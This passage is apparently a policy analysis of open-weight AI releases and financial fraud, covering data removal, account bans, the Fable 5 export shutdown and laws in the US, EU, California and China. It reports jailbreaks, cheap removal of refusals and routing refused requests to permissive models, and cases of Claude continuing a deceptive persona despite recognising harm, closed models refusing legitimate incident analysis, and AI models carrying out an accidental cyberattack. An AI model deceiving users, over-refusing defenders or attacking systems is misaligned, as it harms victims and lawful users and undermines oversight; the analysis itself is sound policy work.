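Removing data helps mainly by making misuse harder. To restore the missing skill, a user has to find suitable material and train the model on it, which takes more expertise than undoing refusals. Moonshot's 81 percent describes the model before anyone has tried to modify it.

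### Why this works poorly for fraud

Data removal is most promising when a crime requires rare knowledge that few honest users need. Most fraud requires no such knowledge. A scammer needs fluent writing, patience and some idea of how banks talk to their customers, all of which a customer-service agent also needs.

Honest work often requires knowledge that sounds criminal. An agent that looks for money laundering has to know how launderers split a large transfer into small ones. If a developer removed that knowledge from the model, it would be worse at catching launderers, while a criminal could still find the method in a newspaper.

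A developer could still remove some specialised material, such as code for stealing passwords or defeating identity checks. That might hinder a fraudster who breaks into accounts, but it would do little against one who persuades victims to send the money themselves.

Fraudsters can also get around refusals by making requests that look harmless. A model can refuse to "write a scam", but a fraudster can ask for a polite payment reminder and change the account number afterwards. This works with closed models too, and no change to the training data would prevent it.

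### How much does one more release add?

If the knowledge is ordinary and other models are available, publishing another model may change little. This is the marginal-risk argument. It compares a release with what closed models, older open-weight models and other tools already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because a developer can do so little after publishing the weights. On most of their biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level, so withholding gpt-oss would have denied attackers little. Moonshot follows similar reasoning in its stated aim of not publishing weights that extend the limit of cyber capability. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's test, but the released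 version scored lower than DeepSeek's model.

Defenders of open releases also point to harms that open models help prevent. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes how Hugging Face responded to a July break-in. A closed US model refused to analyse the attack data because its safeguards misclassified the request as hacking. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A bank's fraud team could have the same problem if it asks a model to analyse real scam messages.

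Critics reply that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each make attackers 5 percent more effective, each increase looks minor, but together they make attackers 63 percent more effective (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well.

The choice of baseline can also hide risk. In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get through jailbreaks. If jailbreaking is difficult, real attackers get less than that from o3, so an open release adds more to what they can do than the comparison suggests. Models with equal scores can still differ in price or in how easily someone can retrain them.

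Wallace and colleagues did not test financial crime. Researchers could measure marginal risk there with an uplift study. They would give one group of testers older models and ordinary software, give another group the new model with its refusals removed, and compare how much simulated victims lose. NIST is taking comments on a draft guide to uplift studies until February 22, 2027. Without such studies, arguments about marginal risk have to rely on what each offence requires.

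For scams, a model that writes better emails probably adds almost no risk, because older models already write convincing ones. Critics have a stronger case about scale. Suppose one target in 1,000 pays, and a gang's staff can handle 5,000 conversations a month. The gang finds five victims a month. If a new model can reliably handle 500,000 conversations a month without staff, the gang finds 500. A test of writing quality would not measure this increase, because the model is no more persuasive than a person.

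Market manipulation depends more on things that no model supplies. Someone who spreads a false rumour to move a share price still needs money and a brokerage account to profit from it, which supports the case for open releases. But a more capable agent could run hundreds of fake investor accounts on social media and adjust their posts as the price moves, which once required many people.

Unsuitable sales, such as selling a risky product to a pensioner who needs safe income, require no secret knowledge. Removing safeguards may also add little when a firm only sets an aggressive sales target, since the models that Ling and colleagues tested often gave clients false return figures without being told to. But most of those models rarely gave a false figure when a user explicitly asked for one. Removing the refusals could therefore make a real difference to a manager who wants an agent that lies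 on command.

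## Who can stop the misuse of a financial agent, and at what point?

A fraudster who has removed a model's refusals still needs somewhere to run it, a way to reach victims and a way to collect their money. Each of these usually involves a company that might notice the fraud. A closed model's developer is one of these companies. Self-hosting an open-weight model removes that check, so stopping the fraud depends more on the other companies, especially those that handle the money.

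### One scam on different kinds of access

Suppose a gang uses an agent to run a fake investment scheme. The agent poses as a successful investor, chats with strangers for weeks, sends them to a fake trading site and moves their payments through a series of accounts.

On a closed service, the gang first needs an account, and the developer can check who is paying for it. Once the agent is running, the developer can examine its requests, look for links to other accounts and ban them all. The dating app or messaging service that carries the messages can close the fake profiles. When a victim pays, the bank may question a large transfer to a new recipient. A broker may notice a client suddenly selling retirement savings, and a cryptocurrency exchange may recognise the receiving address from earlier complaints. The police can seize servers and try to have money frozen, but often only after a victim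 has come forward.

If the gang runs the same agent on downloaded weights, the developer may never learn of it. The download site can remove the model but cannot know what each downloader intends. If the gang rents its hardware, the cloud company knows who pays and can shut the server down, though it would not normally read the agent's conversations. If the gang owns the hardware, no outside company sees the model running. The later stages are the same as before, because the victims still use the same messaging services and banks.

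| Stage | Closed service | Open weights at a host | Self-hosted open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the model | Developer or its cloud partner | Host | Download site, until copies spread |
| Running the agent | Developer | Host | Cloud company, if the gang rents hardware |
| Reaching victims | Developer, messaging services, app stores | Host, messaging services, app stores | Messaging services, app stores |
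| Taking payment | Bank, broker, exchange | Bank, broker, exchange | Bank, broker, exchange |
| Moving the proceeds | Banks, exchanges, police | Banks, exchanges, police | Banks, exchanges, police |

### What account bans have achieved

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a large fraud that used a closed model. A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps with Claude and had it pose as people on them, though the studio advertised the apps as fully human. During two weeks in April, over 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. The scheme relied on the same kind of long, friendly conversation as an investment scam, but users paid to keep chatting rather than to invest.

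Claude's own safeguards did little to stop the studio's deception. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. In a few of the cases Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued in character.

Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted the other AI developers whose models had suggested replies and produced images. It also told Apple and Google how the apps had hidden features from their reviewers. Anthropic does not say how much the victims lost or whether the studio started again with another model.

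OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a case closer to the invented gang. OpenAI banned a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance scams, fake investments in cryptocurrency and gold, and messages impersonating police officers. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. The scammers' messages suggest that they reached hundreds of targets, but the total losses are unknown. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) had already reported bans on scam networks that probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

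These reports are good evidence that developers can find and interrupt fraud, but it is hard to judge from them how much fraud the bans prevent, because the companies publish only cases they caught and rarely know what happened next. Anthropic's analysis of 832 banned accounts is more systematic, but it covers cyberattacks.

A ban's effect depends on how soon it comes and how quickly the gang returns:

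share of time offline = time to return ÷ (time before the ban + time to return)

If a gang operates for 60 days before each ban and needs five days to return, bans keep it offline about 8 percent of the time. Banning it after 10 days instead would raise that to 33 percent, as would keeping the 60 days but delaying its return to 30 days. A five-day return may be realistic for a determined group. When Anthropic banned a platform that gave virus researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, the operator was back within days.

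Customer identity checks also work less well than they should. The dating-app studio bought its access through resellers, which let it keep switching accounts. In another of Anthropic's cases, data thieves used one company's stolen API key for about three weeks.

Fraudsters seem to find closed services useful despite the bans. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily. They used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies.

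The researchers also gave romance-scam conversations to three widely used content filters, which detected none of them. The conversations look harmless because most of the scam is friendly chat. A developer that monitors accounts can also use evidence that these filters lack, such as many accounts sharing a payment method or internet address.

In a separate experiment, 22 volunteers chatted for a week with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI agent. When each partner then asked them to install a harmless app, 46 percent (about ten people) did so for the agent and 18 percent (about four) for the human. The agent ran on two closed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and a single instruction made it hide that it was an AI. The group was small, and the human partners had only six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better.

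### How much fraud uses open-weight models?

There is little public evidence of fraud committed with open-weight models. The closest evidence is a study by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys. According to the OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026), the study found hackers exploiting thousands of open models, including Llama and Gemma, for scams, phishing and other crimes. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary, and "thousands" refers to models, not to scams or victims.

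The lack of cases is little evidence of how common such fraud is. Most of what is known about AI-assisted fraud comes from developers of closed models, who examined their own customers' accounts. A gang that hosts its own model leaves no account records with a developer, and an investigator who finds its fake trading site may not be able to tell which model wrote the gang's messages.

The interviews by Gressel and colleagues are more informative here because they don't depend on any developer's records. They suggest that closed services dominated in these compounds in 2024 and 2025. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, and trafficked labour was still cheaper than automating the work through an API. Neither that fear nor labour's price advantage is likely to last, because a downloaded model need not send anything to its developer and the best open-weight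 models now cost much less to use than the leading closed ones.

A case from outside finance shows that the developer of a closed model cannot shut down a system its model helped build if that system runs on local models. A consultant used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models on the service's own premises. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not affect the system itself.

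A gang could divide its work the same way, using a closed model to build the fake trading site and an open-weight one to talk to victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI may use different models at different points in their work. The covert platform for virus researchers automatically sent a more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse.

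### How the US government had Fable 5 switched off

Banning a customer leaves the model available to everyone else, but in June 2026, US government action made a closed model unavailable worldwide within hours.

On June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The order barred all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It was based on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available.

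Anthropic complied with the US government's directive but disagreed with it. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that if governments recalled models over such narrow findings, developers could hardly release new ones.

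Later tests partly supported the company's position. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If this result is right, the shutdown denied attackers very little. Anthropic was judging its own product, although it says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, also found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong.

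The government relaxed the order in stages, first letting selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. Anthropic meanwhile trained its stricter cybersecurity classifier. The Commerce Department ended the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on July 1. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that customers of the large cloud companies regained access soon afterwards.

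Anthropic made four commitments for future models:

- Government testers will get earlier access to the most capable models and their safeguards.
- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

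*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, seen by Reuters. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions on Anthropic's models if the company failed to do so or if circumstances changed.

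The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting one. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on added capability because weaker models could do the same. An agreed scale might have led to a narrower response than a worldwide shutdown.

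Much of the harm fell on lawful users. A firm whose software relied on Fable 5 lost access to the model even if all its staff were American. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for such companies, warns that moving to another model may require new validation or a regulatory review. A bank could have switched its agent to Opus 4.8 in minutes, but the results of its safety tests on Fable 5 would no longer have applied to the agent in use.

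The shutdown also made open-weight models more attractive. *Model Panic*, published by the R Street Institute, a think tank critical of such restrictions, argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight models and showed that Washington had a "kill switch", a phrase some European lawmakers also used. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, even the US defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

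### When safeguards block the defenders

A lawful user can also lose the use of a closed model in an emergency, even without a government order. This happened to Hugging Face during the July break-in, when closed models refused to analyse the attack and the company used GLM-5.2 instead.

The attacker was an autonomous AI system that left a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, another DeepLearning.AI article, identifies the closed models as Claude Opus and Fable.

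The security team used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the attack, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran on the company's own hardware, the team could analyze the log without sending the stolen credentials in it outside the company's systems.

Hugging Face runs a major download site for open models, so it benefits when people see the value of those models. It still wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to prepare for an emergency by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves. A bank that followed this advice would also have had a working model during Fable 5's suspension.

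When Hugging Face published its account of the attack, it did not know which model was responsible. It turned out that OpenAI's own models had carried out what the DeepLearning.AI article calls an accidental cyberattack. Banning customers doesn't help in such a case, because the developer itself is running the model. Keeping weights private prevents others from copying a model, but outsiders still have to rely on the developer to contain it.

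### What control remains over open weights

The developer of an open-weight model has the most control over misuse when it decides whether to publish the model. After that, it can offer safety tools but cannot make a fraudster install them. When asked about Meta's responsibility for misuse of its open models, a spokesperson declined to answer but pointed to the company's protection tools and responsible use guide, according to a news story reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

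Governments can also try to act before a model is published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints. The Fable 5 order worked because every request went through a service that one company could turn off, but no company can turn off a copy of GLM-5.2 on a gang's own computer. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, also points out that export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods.

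A licence requirement before publication would come early enough, but the United States chose not to impose one in its January 2025 rule on exporting model weights. The Commerce Department judged that the benefits of publishing open weights outweighed the risks at that time, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, and began withdrawing the whole rule that May. A US licence would also not cover many important models, because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, according to Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Their release depends more on Beijing, which as of August 2026 had not yet decided how to balance openness against control, according to Webster (2026) in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*.

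Large hosts are the next group that can stop misuse, because few gangs can easily run a model like GLM-5.2, with its 753 billion parameters, on their own machines. Transmit Security, a security company, expects criminals to use the largest open-weight models mostly through hosted services, though this is a forecast rather than a finding from actual crimes. A host can monitor and ban customers much as a closed developer can. But a banned gang can take its prompts to another host and continue with the same model, so bans work well only if hosts share information about the customers they remove.

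Privacy promises make monitoring harder. The covert platform for virus researchers used a service that stored no customer data, which helped it hide what its users were doing. Banks and evaluators ask for the same guarantee for good reasons. A host could offer it only to customers whose identity and business it has checked, which would protect a bank's files without helping an anonymous buyer hide misuse.

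Cloud companies can cut off parts of an operation other than the model. The dating-app studio ran part of its system on Google Cloud while using models from several developers. Even if it had moved every conversation to open-weight models on its own machines, Google could still have shut down the part on its cloud. Limits on hardware are less promising against fraud, because some open-weight models can run on a personal device, as Hedlin notes, and a scammer's small talk does not need the most capable model. Such limits would do more against crimes that require the largest models.

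Whichever model the gang uses, the money still has to pass through the financial system. In one scam company that Gressel and colleagues studied, 87 percent of the roughly 300 staff found victims and gained their trust, which is the work AI can most easily take over. Senior staff handled the final stage of getting the money, and the researchers expect people to keep doing that work. Even if AI lets the gang talk to many more people, each new victim still has to send a payment, so the gang must either reuse accounts, which makes them easier to spot, or keep opening new ones.

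However, the financial system has so far had a poor record of stopping scams. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years, and that fewer than 0.05 percent of perpetrators are caught. Official registration does not guarantee honesty. Infoblox, a network-security company, found an active bicycle-sharing investment scam that had registered with the US Treasury as a money-services business. Banks also see the fraud late, when the victim already trusts the scammer and may insist on paying.

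Investigators can still connect scams without knowing which model wrote the messages. Group-IB, another security company, says fake trading sites often reuse the same code, chat tools and internet addresses, which can link many of them to one operator. With a closed model, the first warning might come from the developer or, as in OpenAI's Cambodian case, a messaging service, but with a self-hosted model it may come from a bank that has just stopped a payment. If the bank passes on the recipient's account and the trading site's address, the police and other companies can look for the remaining victims.

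## What do AI laws and government policies ask of open-weight releases?

A rule on model releases could take effect before a gang has the weights, much earlier than a bank or the police could act. The United States, the European Union, China and California have adopted or drafted policies on the release of powerful models. These policies differ in how they treat open weights, and most focus on catastrophes such as biological attacks, so they cover ordinary fraud only marginally or not at all.

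### The US testing framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for testing advanced models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA) administers the benchmarks, which are classified, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). They measure advanced cyber capabilities, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a guide by the law firm Taft. A model above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. A clause quoted in NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) rules out using the order to create a licensing requirement.

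Officials showed the resulting framework to AI companies on August 4. People briefed on it told Axios (2026) that day that it covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The public cannot check this wording because the White House decided not to publish the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the thresholds and the list of trusted partners are also unknown. In September, sources told Axios (2026) that the definition of a covered model was still unclear.

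The reported statement protects open models only after release, so it does not rule out a future pre-release review. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

For preventing misuse, the exemption covers the wrong models, because a review before release matters most for weights that nobody can recall. Even without the exemption, a voluntary American scheme would miss many of the most capable open-weight models, which come from Chinese companies with little reason to cooperate. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", the consultant Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. A 30-day review that began when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 would also have ended too late, because the company published the weights on July 27.

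The framework does not cover fraud. A model that was very good at romance scams but poor at hacking would stay below a threshold based on cyber capabilities, whether its weights were open or closed.

### The measures considered against Chinese models

Kimi K3 also revived an argument inside the US government about restricting Chinese open-weight models. Officials had considered several measures in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, and discussed an overlapping set in July and August 2026.

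| Measure | Year considered | Who would have had to change what they do |
|---|---|---|
| Adding developers to the Entity List, a trade blacklist | 2025 and 2026 | American companies that deal with those developers |
| Making hosts guarantee a Chinese model's security and accept liability for breaches | 2025 | American hosts |
| Rules to protect domestic supply chains | 2025 | American companies that use the models |
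| Sanctions | 2026 | Anyone under US law who does business with the developers |
| Banning US cloud companies from doing business with the developers | 2026 | US cloud companies |
| Warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators | 2026 | Nobody by law, though banks would probably take notice |

All these measures depend on companies that obey the law. A gang running the model on its own hardware could ignore them, although a liability rule might make American hosts more careful about whom they serve.

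Officials who worried about holding back innovation stopped the 2025 proposals, but in 2026 the opposition came mainly from industry. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting, OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against the restrictions, fearing they would entrench the two companies' lead. The administration then turned to making American models more competitive. By mid-October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), it had not put any developer on the Entity List over the dispute.

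The blacklist also might not have worked. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai and the GLM models, is already on the Entity List, yet anyone can download GLM-5.3. The list mainly restricts what American companies can supply to a foreign firm, so it does little to restrict files that the firm gives away.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, which means training Kimi K3 on its output. Moonshot denied it. Just Security quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Fable 5 had come out too late to have much influence on Kimi K3. If the accusation were true, it would be a reason to protect Anthropic's property, but it would not show that Kimi K3 is more useful to fraudsters than a model trained another way.

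### What the House committees found

On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. They also asked whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the press release for the report (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

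The most important finding for evaluators is the fifth, that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the evidence that independent researchers found, which is that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned a politically sensitive topic.

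An ordinary benchmark could easily miss such an effect. Suppose a model writes insecure code for 20 percent of normal requests and 30 percent of requests that mention a sensitive topic. If one test question in a thousand mentions such a topic, the average rises by only 0.01 percentage points. To find the difference, an evaluator has to give the model the same tasks with and without the sensitive words. About 300 tasks of each kind would usually be enough to detect a 10-point gap. A bank could test its own agent the same way, for instance by changing only the client's country in a loan file.

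The effect does not have to be deliberate, because training a model to avoid certain subjects could also make it behave worse when they come up. The test is worth running on American models too, since closed models can have hidden weaknesses that depend on the wording of a request.

Other evidence for the finding applies to open-weight models in general. The committees cite an estimate that cutting a Zhipu model's refusal rate from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent would cost $4,400. That is a serious risk, but OpenAI's gpt-oss has the same weakness, so replacing Chinese open-weight models with American ones would not remove it.

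The committees also give an example from finance, in which an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. Although this was a break-in rather than a scam, it shows that attackers already use open-weight models against banks. Stopping American companies from using DeepSeek would not have prevented the attack.

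### Knowing which models are in use

The report's recommendations on tracking models may be more useful to banks than its proposed bans. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year, but a download creates no contract showing who uses the model and for what. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned this only when an outside developer identified it. DoorDash counted 25 Chinese model families in use at the company, excluding any that cost less than $5,000 to run, and said replacing one could take up to six months.

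*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main recommendations. They include a standard for recording where a model comes from, and an AI bill of materials, which lists the models and other components inside a product. With such a list, a bank that bought a customer-service agent could see which model the agent was built on and test for that model's known weaknesses. The list would work only if every supplier in the chain passed on accurate information, and a fraudster would have no reason to keep one.

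The committees also want to ban Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The US government counts finance as critical infrastructure, so the ban could affect some banks, depending on which functions Congress chose. But country of origin is only a rough guide to safety. In the benchmark by Ling and colleagues, the Chinese GLM-5 broke rules much less often than the American GPT-5.4-mini. Defenders of the ban could fairly reply that the benchmark did not test for hidden behaviour that appears only on certain topics. The recommended systematic evaluation of Chinese models would help settle this.

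Congress is also considering a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### A Senate draft with a power to block models

Senators have discussed a stronger measure that would apply to AI developers generally. It would make companies responsible for designing safe products, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government could stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators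 Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).

The draft would be the first federal law to give the government a say before an open-weight release. If officials blocked an American model in time, nobody outside the company would have the weights, but a US order could do much less about weights published in China.

The senators had not published a text by mid-September, and two weeks later the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait for the session between the November election and the new Congress in January (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The draft is aimed at catastrophic risks, and Cruz has mentioned biological and nuclear threats, so it would probably not cover financial fraud. It would also override state AI laws, so the negotiation includes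 California's law, which is already in force.

### California's frontier-model law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report on its risks. They must tell the state about serious safety incidents.

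The law mostly treats open and closed releases alike. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, so publishing the weights triggers the same duties as offering the model through an API. But the required security measures cover only unreleased weights, since anyone can download the released ones. The law also does not require a developer to be able to shut down every copy of its model, which is impossible once the weights are public.

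Unusually, this law covers some fraud. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes theft by false pretences if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and a single incident either kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage or loss of property. An autonomous agent that took $20,000 from each victim would need more than 50,000 victims to pass the financial threshold, and a court would also have to treat all the thefts as one incident. If a gang meaningfully supervised its agent, the thefts would fall outside this part of the definition, however much it stole. The law's duties fall on the model's developer, and the gang would be dealt with under ordinary criminal law.

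### The EU's exemption and its limit

The EU's AI Act partly exempts open-source models. The developer of a general-purpose model must normally prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. A developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free and open-source licence does not have to do this, but it still needs a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of the training data.

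Many open-weight models do not qualify for the open-source exemption. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence is not free and open-source if it bans commercial use or requires very large users to obtain separate permission. The House report notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so their developers could lose the exemption.

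The exemption also ends when a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The usual estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

Training a model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token on 40 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit. Training it on 45 trillion tokens would take 1.08 × 10²⁵, and the model would lose the exemption. A developer can argue that a model above the limit is not dangerous, and the Commission can also designate a model below the limit as posing systemic risk.

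Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how. An open-weight developer can follow much of the code before release, but several measures depend on the developer keeping control of the model afterward.

| Measure in the code | Closed model | Open-weight model |
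|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that hold up against jailbreaks and fine-tuning | The developer can screen requests and control fine-tuning | Users can retrain the model and leave out the screening |
| Monitoring after release | The developer can study its own logs | The developer depends on hosts, users and researchers |
| Reports of serious incidents | The developer may be able to trace the account involved | The developer may never hear of the incident |
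| Restriction or withdrawal if the risk becomes unacceptable | The developer can shut the service down | The developer can stop distributing the model, but copies remain |

The code takes account of how a developer plans to release a model and suggests, among other measures, withholding the weights at first. Z.ai did this for two weeks with GLM-5.3. An open-weight developer's best evidence is probably a worst-case test like OpenAI's, because the developer must show before release what a closed developer can keep checking afterwards.

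The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The rules apply to foreign developers that offer models in the EU, though a fine deters a company less if it has no European business.

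These duties cover only extreme cases of fraud, if any. The code lists four systemic risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation concerns deception that targets large populations or important decision-makers, so it might include a very large automated scam but not an ordinary one.

Since February 2025, a separate part of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, which can be financial. The ban covers open-source systems, and it applies to whoever uses the system as well as to its provider. It adds little against a gang that is already breaking the law, but it could matter for a registered company that uses a deceptive AI sales agent.

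### China's draft export controls

China's government has encouraged open releases but is now considering limits. The Wire China (2026) reports that in a July speech, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to seize a "historic opportunity" to encourage open source and also gave a warning about AI. On October 16, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

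China cannot recall weights that people abroad already have, so how it treats future models matters more. If publishing new weights counts as an export, even a simplified licence would give Beijing a chance to stop a release. The US government has no such chance under its voluntary framework. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from the newsletter ChinaTalk, explains that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Open releases did not stop altogether, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4.

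The ministry lists preventing misuse as one aim, but the draft controls technologies without assessing whether a particular model helps with fraud. China also screens models before companies offer them to the public in China. According to Just Security, that review checks compliance with the government's content controls.

### Should every release have to pass a test?

The Just Security article *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues for the same safety tests for all capable models, American or Chinese, open or closed. A model would need to pass tests on cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control to enter the US market, and regulators could withdraw it if they later found a flaw. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also favours testing all sufficiently capable models and opposes a general ban on open weights. The advantage of this approach is that regulators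 would judge a model by what it can do instead of where it comes from.

Deciding what counts as the same test for open-weight and closed models is difficult. If regulators test models as released, they will miss how easily someone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. If they first remove the open-weight model's safeguards, it could fail while an equally capable closed model passes because its service blocks dangerous requests. The difference in risk may justify that result, but open-weight developers would reasonably see it as a stricter rule for them. The proposed tests also do not cover fraud.

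The July letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" argues that open models speed up innovation and strengthen cybersecurity, and asks for continued access "with proportionate safeguards". Just Security counts 179 companies behind it, later joined by OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon. Amodei disagreed about cybersecurity because he thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 against an intruder supports the letter, and the South Korean bank attacks support Amodei, but these cases are too few to show which effect is larger.

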